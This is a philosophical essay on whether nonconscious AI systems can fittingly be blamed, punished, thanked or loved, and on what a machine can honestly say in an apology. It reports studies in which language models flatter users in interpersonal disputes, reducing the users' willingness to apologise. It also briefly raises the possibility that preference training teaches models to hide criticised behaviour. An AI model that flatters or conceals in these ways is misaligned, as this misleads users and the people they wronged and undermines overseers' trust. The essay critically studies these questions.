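In 2021 the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Darby Vickers set out two conditions for an AI system to be morally responsible on a Strawsonian view. People must be naturally disposed to respond to it with reactive attitudes, and it must really have the capacities that members of the moral community ordinarily have. These include being able to have reactive attitudes, to see other people's attitudes as demands, and to respond to them. The second condition concerns what makes people's reactive attitudes toward the system fitting.

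Smith and Vickers take the idea of ordinary capacities from Pamela Hieronymi, who reads Strawson as saying that our practices suit people with the capacities most of us have. They also think that reactive attitudes partly consist of emotions, and they conclude that only "strong AI", which behaves like a normal agent and has an inner life, could be responsible. "Weak AI" might behave in exactly the same way, but they compare resenting it to blaming a coffee table that you bang your knee on, because weak AI has no inner life or will and so cannot express ill will.

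One objection is that weak AI will become so common that its capacities count as ordinary. Smith and Vickers reply that we wouldn't start treating children as fully responsible if their number suddenly soared. This is a good answer, but it also suggests that being ordinary isn't what matters. We exempt children because they don't yet understand enough or control themselves well enough, however many of them there are. Nearly everyone in the moral community can feel resentment, but that doesn't explain why someone must be able to feel it in order to deserve it. A woman so placid that she had never resented anyone, and perhaps never could, would still be to blame if she stood on people's feet because she was in a hurry.

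Smith and Vickers's distinction also leaves out the case that matters most here, a system like the delivery machine that has aims, weighs reasons and can understand a protest but has no inner life. A coffee table lacks all of these. By defining weak AI as having neither an inner life nor a will, they assume that a will has to be felt.

Companies raise doubts about the assumption that resentment is fitting only toward something with feelings. Deborah Tollefsen argued in 2003 that people resent tobacco companies as a whole for lying about cigarettes, and not only the executives who ran them. She asked whether a group's behaviour shows ill will and whether the group is capable of moral address. Neither question is about feelings. She thought a group can be capable of moral address because it can gather relevant information and deliberate about what it ought to do. Although a critic can point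 out that a company's members have feelings, the company can treat smokers with contempt without any member feeling contempt for them. The ill will may lie in what the company was prepared to do to smokers for money.

Individual people can also show ill will without feeling it. Strawson listed indifference alongside contempt and malevolence. A man who keeps standing on the woman's foot because he is absorbed in his phone may feel nothing about her, and she resents that indifference.

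A strong reply on behalf of Smith and Vickers is that indifference is an insult only when it comes from someone who could have cared. Nobody resents a coffee table for being indifferent. On this view, it is fitting for the woman to resent the man on his phone, because he could have felt concern for her, but not the machine, which never could. This holds even if both stayed for five seconds and ranked her pain equally low.

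The reply assumes that caring about her would mean feeling something. She demanded that the man take her pain seriously enough to move. If he had moved for that reason, while feeling only irritation at the interruption, he would have met her demand. A machine that could have given her pain more weight, but didn't, could also have met it. This seems to me enough to justify a limited resentment over how little her pain counted in the decision. It doesn't justify resenting the machine for spite or for enjoying her discomfort, since it is capable of neither.

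Even if this is right, it will be hard to tell which systems qualify. Smith and Vickers suggest borrowing a rule from octopus research, by which we attribute a human-like capacity only when nothing else explains the behaviour. This rule would be extremely strict for language models. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so imitation will nearly always be another possible explanation for a moving apology.

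### Holding a machine responsible anyway

All these arguments make the fittingness of blame depend on something in the machine. Others start from our practices. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, describe this as a dispute over whether being responsible comes before holding responsible. On one view, blame is appropriate only if the machine already has certain capacities, such as control over what it does. On the other, which they trace to Strawson, our practices of holding one another responsible determine what responsibility is.

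A theory of responsibility that starts with practices risks implying that a popular practice could make anything responsible. If most people began to blame toddlers for their tantrums, toddlers would not become blameworthy. Oimann and Tollon explain that theorists who start with practices usually avoid this result by requiring the attitudes to be fitting as well as common. But these theorists must then explain what makes an attitude fitting, which reopens the argument about capacities.

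Tigard uses the idea that holding responsible comes first to argue that we can hold AI systems responsible in some ways. He wants to avoid a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and nobody seems responsible because no person had enough control over it. He looks for general ways to hold many kinds of thing responsible, including sanctions and training that would change how a system behaves. He compares his account with Helen Nissenbaum's 1990s proposals for restoring accountability in computing, which included explicit standards of care and strict liability for producers. He accepts that the result will differ from the robust responsibility we attribute to people.

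The proposal could be useful, since pedestrians will be safer if the delivery machine loses access to busy pavements until it moves more carefully. But this is how we treat things when we take the objective attitude to them. Strawson criticised philosophers who justified blame by its good effects on behaviour, because they left out the demand for good will that blame expresses. A fence would also keep the machine off people's feet, but it would not be holding the machine responsible. Tigard anticipates that some philosophers will be dissatisfied for this reason. His argument gives us grounds for making machines answer to human standards, but not for thinking that resentment towards them is fitting.

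Even a machine that behaved better than people might not belong in our practices. Ho argues in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, drawing on Strawson's attitudes and T. M. Scanlon's work on relationships, that humans and robots would still differ morally if robots behaved just as well. This has some force for attitudes that depend on a shared history, such as disappointment in an old friend. But the woman could resent the man on the bus for treading on her even though they had no prior relationship.

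### Gratitude and love

Suppose the machine moves off a woman's foot at once, then misses its deadline because it stays to help her to a bench. On Strawson's account, gratitude is fitting if these actions showed good will towards her, but not if the machine was only protecting its owner from a complaint. She therefore has something to be grateful for if good will can consist in giving weight to her needs for her sake, but has only been lucky if it must involve warmth.

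Gratitude usually also includes a wish to do something in return. If nothing can be good or bad for the machine, the woman cannot return the favour by making its life better. She could still help it deliver the parcel, which is what it was trying to do. Similarly, after someone has died, we sometimes thank them by giving money to a cause they cared about. So a machine's lack of welfare makes gratitude towards it unusual, but not clearly unfitting.

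In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) argues more boldly that sophisticated AI systems could be appropriate objects of reactive attitudes such as love even if they were not conscious, and that they could therefore be appropriate objects of moral concern. He means that love would be fitting, not just that people will become attached to machines. The claim has some initial appeal because we often say that we love people for their kindness, their humour or how they treat others, and a nonconscious system might reliably act kindly.

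But loving someone also involves wanting things to go well for her, for her own sake. People love old boats and spend a lot of money repairing them, yet few would say that a boat is owed anything. If nothing matters to the machine, it is hard to see how anyone could want things to go well for it, except in the way a boat's owner wants the hull to stay dry. Antill needs to explain how a system that feels nothing can have a good of its own. He could answer, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggested, that its goals give it one, but this will persuade only people who already doubt that welfare depends on experience.

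Troy Jollimore raises a different worry in *This Endless Space*, which discusses a man's love for Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*. A relationship with a machine might feel entirely satisfying and still lack some of what we most want from love, such as being loved back, whether or not the person in it can tell. This worry is about what the human lover receives. It doesn't show that his own love is unfitting, since people can fittingly love someone who will never love them back.

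Love is also an awkward test of whether blame is fitting. Strawson thought the objective attitude could include some kinds of love, though not the kind two adults feel for each other. Parents love a newborn baby long before it can do anything they could resent it for. If Antill is right, the woman might have a reason not to stamp on the machine's foot, but she would need a separate argument to blame it for standing on hers.

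## Can blame work on a system that cannot be hurt by it?

Being blamed usually hurts. When the woman tells the man on the bus that he should have looked where he was standing, he is embarrassed, and that is partly why he will look next time. A machine without consciousness wouldn't be embarrassed. Even if the machine had given her pain too little weight and resentment was fitting, she might wonder what expressing her resentment could achieve.

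### Shame and punishment

The philosopher Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), argues that it would be irrational to censure a machine without consciousness. Moral agents are accountable for what they do, and Himma thinks that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame. This argument could succeed even if the machine understood right and wrong. Himma also thinks that consciousness is needed to meet the usual requirements for moral agency, which are choosing freely and telling right from wrong. Telling right from wrong takes abilities such as grasping basic moral principles and noticing which facts make them relevant. Semler lists him among those who hold that nothing can deliberate or understand without consciousness.

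Himma's claim is plausible if the point of censure is to make someone ashamed, but we often have other aims. Suppose a man pushes to the front of a queue and cannot feel shame about it. It would still be rational to object if that would make him go to the back. The objection would also show the people he pushed past that someone thought he had wronged them. Himma needs to explain why shame has to be the only way censure changes what people do.

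Véliz has a stronger case about punishment. She says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing freedom is a punishment only for a being that values freedom. Suppose the owner of the delivery machine frustrates its aims by shutting it in a cupboard for a week, where it can't deliver parcels. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wrote about military robots in 2007, thought that frustrating a machine's aims would not be enough to punish it. In his view, the suffering of those we punish has to matter so much that we would feel we had done something terrible if they turned out to be innocent. If the owner finds that he has shut up the wrong machine, he may regret the late parcels, but he will hardly feel that he has done something terrible.

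So the machine may be impossible to punish. But most blame consists of words, and words can change what a hearer does without hurting.

### Blame as practice

Some philosophers justify blame by its effects. The crudest version of this view, which Strawson rejected, justifies blame only as a way to discourage bad behaviour. Victoria McGeer and Manuel Vargas defend a subtler version, in which responding well to moral reasons is a skill that people have to keep practising. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant 2024) explains and develops this version, comparing the skill to mountain biking and contrasting it with lactose intolerance, which requires no effort to maintain. McGeer argues that people can't maintain the skill alone, because they learn shared norms, and keep up with changes in them, by seeing how others respond to what they do. Vargas describes the purpose of holding people responsible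 as "building better beings".

Suppose a doctor jokes about a patient who can hear her, and he objects. She knew that patients deserve respect, but hadn't noticed that she was humiliating him. A week later, she stops herself from discussing another patient as if he were not in the room. The first patient's objection has done what McGeer and Vargas hope blame will do, because she now notices a reason she would have missed, in a situation nobody had complained about. If she had only learned to tell her jokes more quietly, the objection would have changed her behaviour without making her more sensitive to moral reasons.

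One attraction of this view is that it doesn't require people to know exactly why they act. Vallor and Vierkant cite experiments in which showing people a national flag too briefly for them to notice led them to vote for more centrist parties. Researchers dispute how reliable such findings are. But if influences like these are common, we often can't give the true reasons for what we did, and it may seem unfair to blame us as though we could. McGeer and Vargas can answer that blame is still justified if it helps us do better.

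If blame is justified because it makes an agent more sensitive to moral reasons, it seems it should also be justified for any machine that criticism makes more sensitive to them. The doctor example doesn't depend on how bad she felt. Preference training already changes language models in response to criticism, but it may only be teaching them to hide the behaviour people criticise.

### Gogoshin's rule-abiding robots

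Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that a robot could be responsible without being sensitive to moral reasons, because our practices don't produce that sensitivity in people either. In her example, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend finds out and resents him. The man already knew that he should keep his promises, so the resentment doesn't teach him why it was wrong to break this one. It may give him new obligations, such as apologising, but otherwise it only hurts him, and next time he may turn up just to avoid being hurt again. Gogoshin compares this to conditioning. She adds that fear of embarrassment can distract people from the moral reason, which here is that his friend needed help.

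We are also poor at checking why people behave well. We can't see their motives, they often invent reasons afterwards, and we rarely ask people why they did the right thing. A man who helps only to impress onlookers therefore gets the same approval as anyone else. Gogoshin concludes that our practices reflect and cultivate only the ability to behave reliably as moral norms require. If that is all it takes to be a responsible agent, a robot could be one. She leaves it to others to say whether engineers can build robots that follow moral norms. She thinks many people lack moral autonomy, which she defines as acting directly for moral reasons, and she doesn't consider it a realistic goal for robots.

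Gogoshin moves too quickly from the evidence we use to the thing we are judging. A doctor may detect an infection by taking a patient's temperature, but she wants to cure the infection, and she will disregard the reading if the thermometer turns out to be faulty. In the same way, the friend would stop resenting the man if he learned that the man had stayed at the bar to give somebody first aid. Gogoshin accepts that we care about motives and says only that our practices can't track them well enough, but a practice that tracks motives badly is still a way of judging motives. The resentment may also have taught the man more than she allows, since he knew that promises matter but perhaps not how much his friend was relying on him.

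Gogoshin's standard also has an odd consequence. She holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them, and so are not really responsible. A lifelong bully would then escape the blame that a kind man would deserve for bullying someone once. By the same reasoning, a machine that stood on everyone's feet would not be responsible, so the woman could properly blame a machine for standing on her foot only if it rarely stood on anyone's.

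Gogoshin admits that blaming robots could create a "blame vacuum". The philosopher Dina Babushkina has argued that nobody could meaningfully hold a robot to account, because it can't feel condemnation or guilt. Gogoshin replies that being responsible is different from being a sensible target for active blame, and that we already struggle to get satisfaction from some people who wrong us, such as those with severe addictions. She proposes institutions that would help such people make amends, or do so on their behalf, and thinks these could also deal with harm done by robots. That would help the woman, but it doesn't require holding the robot responsible, just as a fund could compensate people hit by falling branches without anyone blaming the trees.

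### Machine guilt

Zac Cogley, in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, argues that people could properly blame a machine built to respond to blame. He takes his main example from Sparrow, who imagined an autonomous aircraft bombing soldiers who had clearly shown they wanted to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow thought it might be unfair to hold the programmers or the commanding officer responsible, and pointless to punish the aircraft. Cogley thinks a future aircraft could itself deserve the blame.

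Cogley argues that a machine working among people will meet situations nobody foresaw and will sometimes make mistakes, and that people's criticism is a good source of information about those mistakes. Engineers therefore have reason to give it what he calls "machine guilt". The machine has to represent that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and these representations have to change how it values similar actions in future. Human guilt also corrects errors in this way, at least in part, and Cogley thinks a machine could do it without feeling anything.

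Suppose the delivery machine assigns a penalty of 1 to each second of the woman's pain and a penalty of 8 to late delivery. Staying on her foot for five seconds adds up to 5 and moving adds up to 8, so it stays. She objects, and the machine infers that it has been undervaluing pain and doubles the penalty to 2 a second. In the same situation, staying would now add up to 10, so it would move. It would also wait behind a man with a broken arm if pushing past would hurt him for five seconds, although nobody has complained about that.

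But if every complaint doubled the machine's penalty for causing discomfort, two unfair ones would raise it to 8 a second. The machine would then make an urgent delivery late to spare someone two seconds of mild discomfort. Machine guilt therefore improves a machine only if the machine can tell whether it deserves the criticism. Such a machine would do more than Gogoshin requires and come closer to having the skill that McGeer and Vargas describe.

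Cogley says that someone deserves blame when it would be fitting for blame to serve its usual functions in their case. Two of these functions are judging that an action was wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. A machine that had done wrong and could acknowledge it would deserve blame in both these ways. People who believe that wrongdoers also deserve to suffer will say that Cogley has left out the most important part. But the woman may not want the machine to suffer. She wants it to admit that it treated her badly and to stop treating people that way, and it could do both.

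Cogley is less convincing about punishment. He accepts that punishment, strictly speaking, has to harm someone, so he uses "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a machine in a way that expresses condemnation. He argues that if we harm human offenders only to teach them or deter others, it would be better to get the same results without the harm, and that if we harm them because we enjoy it, we should be ashamed. But he admits that engineers could build a machine that revised its values as soon as somebody told it that it had done wrong. Punishment* would not teach such a machine anything more, and destroying a machine prevents it from learning.

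The remaining reason for punishment is to show the victims' side that their lives count. Sparrow insisted that we owe this even to our enemies. An army might show it by scrapping the aircraft in a public ceremony. But Véliz's word "staging" seems about right for such a ceremony, since the dead soldiers' families could fairly ask what anyone had given up apart from the price of an aircraft.

### What vulnerability means

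Vallor and Vierkant share McGeer and Vargas's view of what blame is for, but they don't think it extends to machines. They argue that people can improve one another by blame because they are vulnerable to one another. A wrongdoer can harm someone by what he does, and her reaction can hurt him through shame, guilt, alienation and exclusion. These injuries motivate him to do better. His vulnerability also gives her duties, such as listening carefully to his answer. They argue that AI systems are not vulnerable in any comparable way.

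It isn't obvious whether being vulnerable in this sense requires feelings or only having something to lose. In one of Vallor and Vierkant's examples, a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis that leaves a patient permanently disabled, putting her own reputation, confidence, financial security, legal position and professional status at stake. She could lose most of these without feeling anything. But Vallor and Vierkant say the machine parts of a system are invulnerable because those parts lack the necessary moral and emotional experiences. *The Vulnerability Gap*, the Centre for Technomoral Futures' outline of a doctoral project the two are supervising, likewise describes AI systems as non-sentient and incapable of responding with feeling. So they seem to treat feeling as essential, at least for machines.

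Critics of machine responsibility have good reason to require more than having something to lose, because almost anything with a goal would meet that condition. If the delivery machine lost access to busy pavements whenever it hurt someone, it would have something to lose, given its aims. A chess program whose queen is under attack also has something to lose in this thin sense.

If vulnerability requires feeling, Vallor and Vierkant have to show that blame can't work without it. They reply to Gogoshin that responsibility practices aim to produce moral agents, not just good behaviour. They say machines behave well only because the people who design, use and regulate them understand moral reasons. They borrow the philosopher Per-Erik Milam's comparison to an asteroid, which isn't a responsible agent just because we can steer it away from Earth.

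This is a good reply to Gogoshin, whose robots only have to conform. It is weaker against a machine that waits behind the man with the broken arm because it understands why the woman objected. Vallor and Vierkant doubt that a machine could understand her objection. But if one did, and changed its behavior for that reason, it is hard to see why her blame would have failed just because the machine felt no shame.

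Vallor and Vierkant allow that something else might replace the motivating effect of blame, but argue that we would still need exchanges between people who can hurt each other, because these help us to understand ourselves, trust one another and care for one another. If they are right, people might lose these benefits by dealing with machines, but it doesn't follow that a machine couldn't learn from being blamed.

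One of their own examples suggests that the ability to change things matters more than the ability to be hurt. An airline's automated systems have stranded a passenger and lost his bag. Shouting at the woman at the desk would upset her, but she can't rebook him, find the bag or phone anyone who can. Being hurt doesn't help her do better, because she did nothing wrong and can't fix the problem. The delivery machine can't be hurt by anger, but it can change its plans.

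### Can a company feel guilty?

People blame companies, and some companies improve in response. Companies feel nothing themselves, but they can lose money, customers and their reputation. If a company can respond to blame with something like guilt, perhaps a machine could too.

In "Corporate Crocodile Tears?" (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argued that a company can have functional equivalents of guilt and indignation, which are states that play the same role in the company's actions as those attitudes play in a person's. They were responding to philosophers who accept that a company can have its own beliefs and aims, but doubt that it can be a full moral agent because they think moral agents must be capable of such attitudes.

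A person who felt guilty about selling child car seats with a faulty buckle would believe that she had done wrong, keep returning to it, want to make amends and take care not to do it again. If a company had sold the seats, its board might accept that the company did wrong and discuss the buckle at every meeting until the matter was settled. The company might recall the seats, compensate the families and change how it tests its products. If it then found that a supplier had faked the buckle's safety certificate, it might show its equivalent of indignation by protesting, demanding an explanation and refusing to buy anything more until it got one.

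The paper's title raises the suspicion that a company's remorse is only for show. We can often check whether it is. If this company apologises while its sales are falling but goes on selling the same seats in countries where no one has noticed the fault, its remorse is for show. If it recalls those seats too, it is responding to the danger to children as well as to the bad publicity.

A critic can again reply that all this comes from the company's conscious members. Perhaps the company recalls the seats only because a director lies awake picturing a child in a crash. On this view, an agent with no conscious members couldn't have guilt.

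This is too simple, because a company's guilt doesn't always match its members' guilt. If everyone who approved the buckle has retired, their successors have nothing to feel guilty about, but the company can still acknowledge what it did and pay for it. Or every employee may be ashamed while the company does nothing, because none of them can order a recall. So an agent can respond to blame as a guilty person would even when nobody in it feels guilty.

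But the objection still has some force. The successors don't feel guilty about the buckle, but they understand what could happen to a child in the seat, and most of them would be horrified by it. Nobody has ever seen a company recall anything without people like this. The philosopher Christian List thinks that compliance departments and ethics committees could enable a company to make moral judgments. According to Gogoshin, he believes that some AI systems could be responsible for similar reasons, but a company's departments and committees are made up of people with feelings.

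We already blame companies, which have no feelings of their own, and we judge their responses mainly by what they acknowledge, repair and change. That counts against Himma's claim that censure is rational only when its target can feel ashamed. But the analogy doesn't show that an agent, such as a machine, could respond well if no part of it could feel. Suppose nonconscious systems gradually took over every job in the company, and it went on recalling faulty seats exactly as before. People who accept functional equivalents would say that the company could still be guilty, while their critics would say that it was now only behaving as if it were.

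### Do the makers escape?

Véliz's main worry is still that blaming machines would let their makers escape blame. She adds that it would encourage people to design and use machines recklessly, for no benefit. AIhub similarly objects that calling a machine's independence "moral agency" helps deflect responsibility, and notes that the European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

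An experiment that Cogley describes gives some support to this worry. In 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues had people play a game in which they had to find seven objects. A robot called Robovie then insisted that they had found only five, although they had all found more than enough to win. In a survey afterwards, 65% held Robovie at least partly accountable, while nobody thought a vending machine would be accountable. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, and 71% of the participants believed that it was acting entirely on its own. Those participants couldn't have known whom else to blame, but people who deal with a company's machines are often in the same position.

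The makers and users of machines may also find it easier to excuse themselves. Vallor and Vierkant report that some artists who use image generators are unmoved when critics accuse them of taking other people's work without credit. They suggest that the same artists would be mortified if someone caught them copying such work by hand.

These are good reasons to be careful about whom we blame, but Véliz argues as if blame were a fixed quantity to be divided up. If two men rob a shop, each is to blame for the robbery, and adding a third robber would not make either of them less to blame. An employer who sets impossible deadlines is partly to blame when a tired driver crashes, even if the driver should have stopped. Whoever made the delivery machine count a late parcel as eight times worse than a second of someone's pain did something wrong, whether or not the machine is also responsible for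 staying on the woman's foot. Cogley agrees that programmers and commanders who act wrongly should bear their part of the responsibility. Compensation is different, because once somebody has replaced the woman's shoe, nobody else needs to. The machine owns nothing, so its maker or owner will have to pay.

When an AI system makes a mistake, it is often hard to work out which people to blame. Vallor and Vierkant compare a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis with an automated system that does the same. Even if the doctor can't explain her error, she and the patient both know that she has to answer for it. A team of engineers, data scientists and medical staff checks samples of the system's results, but none of them has met the patient. Vallor and Vierkant then imagine that a single doctor invented, built and deployed the system. She might understand its mistake no better than the team did, but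 she would clearly have to answer for it. They conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from dividing the work among many people, which is also how large companies avoid answering to those they harm. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues more generally that the responsibility gap in AI comes down to this problem of "many hands" or to the question of whether groups can be responsible.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. But a patient who writes to ten partly responsible people may still get no reply, because each expects one of the others to answer. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* suggests that people can deliberately take on responsibility that would otherwise belong to nobody. Before switching on an AI system, a hospital could name someone who will meet the patients it harms and who has the power to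 change how the hospital uses the system. Without that power, this person would be in the same position as the woman on the airline desk.

People can also blame makers too much. John Danaher warns that if punishing a robot doesn't satisfy people's desire for retribution, they may look for a scapegoat, such as a programmer who took every reasonable precaution. We should therefore ask what each person could have foreseen and done differently, instead of blaming whoever would suffer most from it.

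The woman also has a practical reason to complain to the maker, which may have built ten thousand machines with the same settings. If she persuades the one on her foot to give more weight to pain, the others will carry on as before unless the maker corrects them too. The maker therefore cannot answer her complaint just by saying that the machine has already apologised.

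## What is such responsiveness worth to the people who receive it?

The woman with the machine on her foot wants the pain to stop. She may also want the machine to understand why it was wrong to stand there, and she may want someone to care that it hurt her. She can get any one of these without the others. A lift door that reopens stops squeezing an arm without understanding anything. A bystander who can't move the machine may understand perfectly and be very upset, but the woman's pain continues.

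A nonconscious system can stop the harm, which is most of what anyone wants when their toe is about to break. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether such a system can understand. It may be able to give a person's pain weight for that person's sake, but it can't be upset about it, so whether it can mind the pain depends on what minding is. People who have lost a parent often want someone to be upset alongside them, because nobody can undo what happened. Sympathy is therefore a likely example of something that a system without feelings can't supply.

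### The same words from a person and from a machine

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments, with 6,282 participants, on how much the apparent source of sympathy matters. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. In the first experiment, 725 participants described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote back, and then rated the reply.

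Participants who thought a person had written the reply found it more empathic than those who thought an AI had, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random participant from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Across the experiments, replies labelled human also felt more supportive and left participants in a better mood. Participants rated these replies lower when they suspected that the writer had used AI. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about the participant or sharing their feelings.

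Dora Zhao, a doctoral student, repeated the first experiment with a newer model in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (2025). Among the 272 participants she analysed, the difference was somewhat larger than in the original (d = 0.47). The label had no statistically significant effect on how well the writer seemed to understand participants, but it did affect how much the writer seemed to share their feelings and to care. The replication was a class project without peer review, but Rubin and colleagues had found the same pattern in a later experiment of their own. Empathy ratings were high even when participants thought a machine was replying, averaging 8.5 out of 10, compared with 9.2 when they thought a person was.

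The label seems to matter less to people who are only reading. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to judge advice written for a friend whose relationship might be ending. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half, and some of the labels were false. In both experiments, with 641 and 500 participants, readers thought GPT-4's advice was better and showed more understanding and more motivation to help, regardless of the label. The label had no significant effect in the first experiment, though nearly a third of the original participants couldn't correctly recall their instructions. In the second, which displayed the label on every page, advice labelled as human scored 3.41 out of 5 for sharing the friend's emotions, compared with 3.08 for advice labelled as AI. The human label also raised ratings of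 overall quality.

In Festor and colleagues' study, advice written by people scored no higher on emotional empathy than GPT-4's. They suggest that machines will fail at emotional empathy because they can't experience anyone's emotions, and that their results support this. But if GPT-4 failed, it was because of what readers believed about it, not because of anything missing from its words.

### Bias or good judgment?

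A label saying whether a person or a machine wrote a sympathetic message can matter in a way that an expensive label on a wine does not, because the source of the message can affect whether it is true. "I've been worrying about you all day" is true only if somebody has been worrying, so it may be true from a person but is false from a nonconscious system. A correct description of what you are going through is correct whoever wrote it. So if people are responding to what the words could truthfully report, the label should matter most for shared feeling and least for understanding, which is roughly what these researchers found.

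Some of the preference for human responses is probably still prejudice. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine wrote the text* describes an experiment in which people rated therapy transcripts. Once they knew the true sources, they scored the human transcripts much higher for empathy, but also for factual correctness and professionalism. A reader who can't check a claim may reasonably rely on its source, but that doesn't easily explain why knowing the source would make a transcript seem more professional.

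The people in Rubin's experiments who were most comforted wrongly believed that a person had written to them. A widow who treasures a letter from her husband's old colleague would probably be dismayed to learn that a program had sent it and that he had never seen it. She wanted him to have thought about her husband, not just to feel as though he had. Ratings of how a reply feels therefore can't fully measure its worth.

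A reply from a machine without consciousness may still be worth something to the person who receives it. A man who can't sleep after a row with his son may find that a machine's questions help him work out what to say in the morning. Good questions can do this even if nobody shares his distress. People already seem to look to machines and friends for different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people sought advice about a personal problem, emotional support mattered much more to them from someone close than from an AI. There was no significant difference for practical advice or new perspectives.

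Machine-written sympathy may also make human sympathy worth less. Participants found a person's reply less empathic when they suspected that the person had used AI. *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, a Hebrew University press release about the research, warns that messages may stop seeming sincere if people start to assume that AI wrote all of them. The colleague who wrote to the widow without AI would then find it harder to comfort her.

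### Liking a reply that lets you down

Suppose the man on the bus steps on the woman's foot and gets off without apologising. That evening he asks a chatbot whether he was rude. It replies that buses are crowded and that he has had a hard week. He feels understood, gives the answer a thumbs-up and forgets about her.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how this kind of flattery affects people. They first tested eleven language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the figure may not hold for current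 models.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined having written one of four posts from the forum, without knowing the forum's verdict, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. All participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The repair questions, listed in the version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues released in 2025, asked whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

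| Experiment | Belief in being right, after flattery | Willingness to repair, after flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Yet participants rated the quality of the flattering replies 9–15% higher. In the experiments that didn't vary the label, they also trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it objective or fair.

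The comparison may make flattery look somewhat worse than it is. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat whatever the participant had done as unjustified and morally unacceptable. A woman whose flatmate was to blame would have heard that she was in the wrong, and might have planned an apology she didn't owe. So we can't tell how much of the 10% difference came from flattery and how much from condemnation. The imagined disputes are more informative, because the disapproving reply in those cases agreed with the forum. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, and they report that people often took neutral replies as approval.

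Ibrahim and colleagues did compare flattery with neutrality, in an experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with a flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This is consistent with the earlier results, since someone can feel less need to apologise to a friend without blaming the friend more. But it suggests that a single flattering conversation may do less harm than the comparison with a disapproving chatbot implies.

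In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Flattery slightly lowered people's satisfaction with their real social interactions, which the flattered group rated 5.51 out of 7 and the neutral group 5.70, although the flattered group spent no less time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the system kept no record of earlier conversations.

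These results help explain how a reply can please someone and still fail him. The man from the bus can rate the chatbot's answer, but the woman whose foot he trod on never sees it, so his rating reflects what the answer did for him and not the apology she didn't get. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person at all. The answer also fails the man. He asked because he wasn't sure how he had behaved, and an outside view is useful only if it might differ from his own.

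In a study by Cheng and colleagues, flattery had the same effect on participants' judgment whether they were told a person or an AI had written the replies, so lack of feeling is not to blame. A loyal friend who always took his side would let him down in the same way. A nonconscious system that asked "Did you say anything to her?" would have helped them both more, even if he had liked it less.

### What a machine can honestly say

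A nonconscious system can provide most of what people want from an apology. By fetching ice and changing its plans after standing on the woman's foot, the delivery machine met the requirements in two of Cheng's three questions about repair. The words of the apology are harder to judge, because a person apologizing usually expresses several things at once: who did what, that it was wrong, that he is sorry, and that he will try not to do it again.

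| What the machine says | When this is honest | When it would mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| "I was standing on your foot" | It has checked, and it was | It agrees with anyone who sounds angry |
| "That was wrong" | It can explain why, and would say the same of another machine | It says this after every complaint |
| "It was my decision" | It could have moved, and weighed her pain too lightly | An operator was holding it there |
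| "I'll be more careful" | It will keep the change it has made | It will have lost the change by morning |
| "I feel terrible" | Never, if it feels nothing | Whenever she might believe it |

Only "I feel terrible" requires consciousness. A conscious person can mislead someone in all the other ways, and many do.

"I'm sorry" is less clear. When a railway company puts up a notice saying it is sorry for a delay, passengers take it to mean that the company accepts that it let them down, not that it feels remorse. The machine could say "I'm sorry" in this sense, as long as the woman was likely to take it that way. But if its designers gave it a catch in its voice, or a pause as though it were struggling to speak, they would be encouraging her to believe it felt remorse when it didn't. The designers would be deceiving her, whether or not the machine could intend to deceive anyone.

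Telling her that it is a machine might not be enough. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Nobody there was receiving an apology, so the result may not carry over. Still, the result gives designers a reason to leave out the catch in the voice rather than rely on a notice to cancel its effect.

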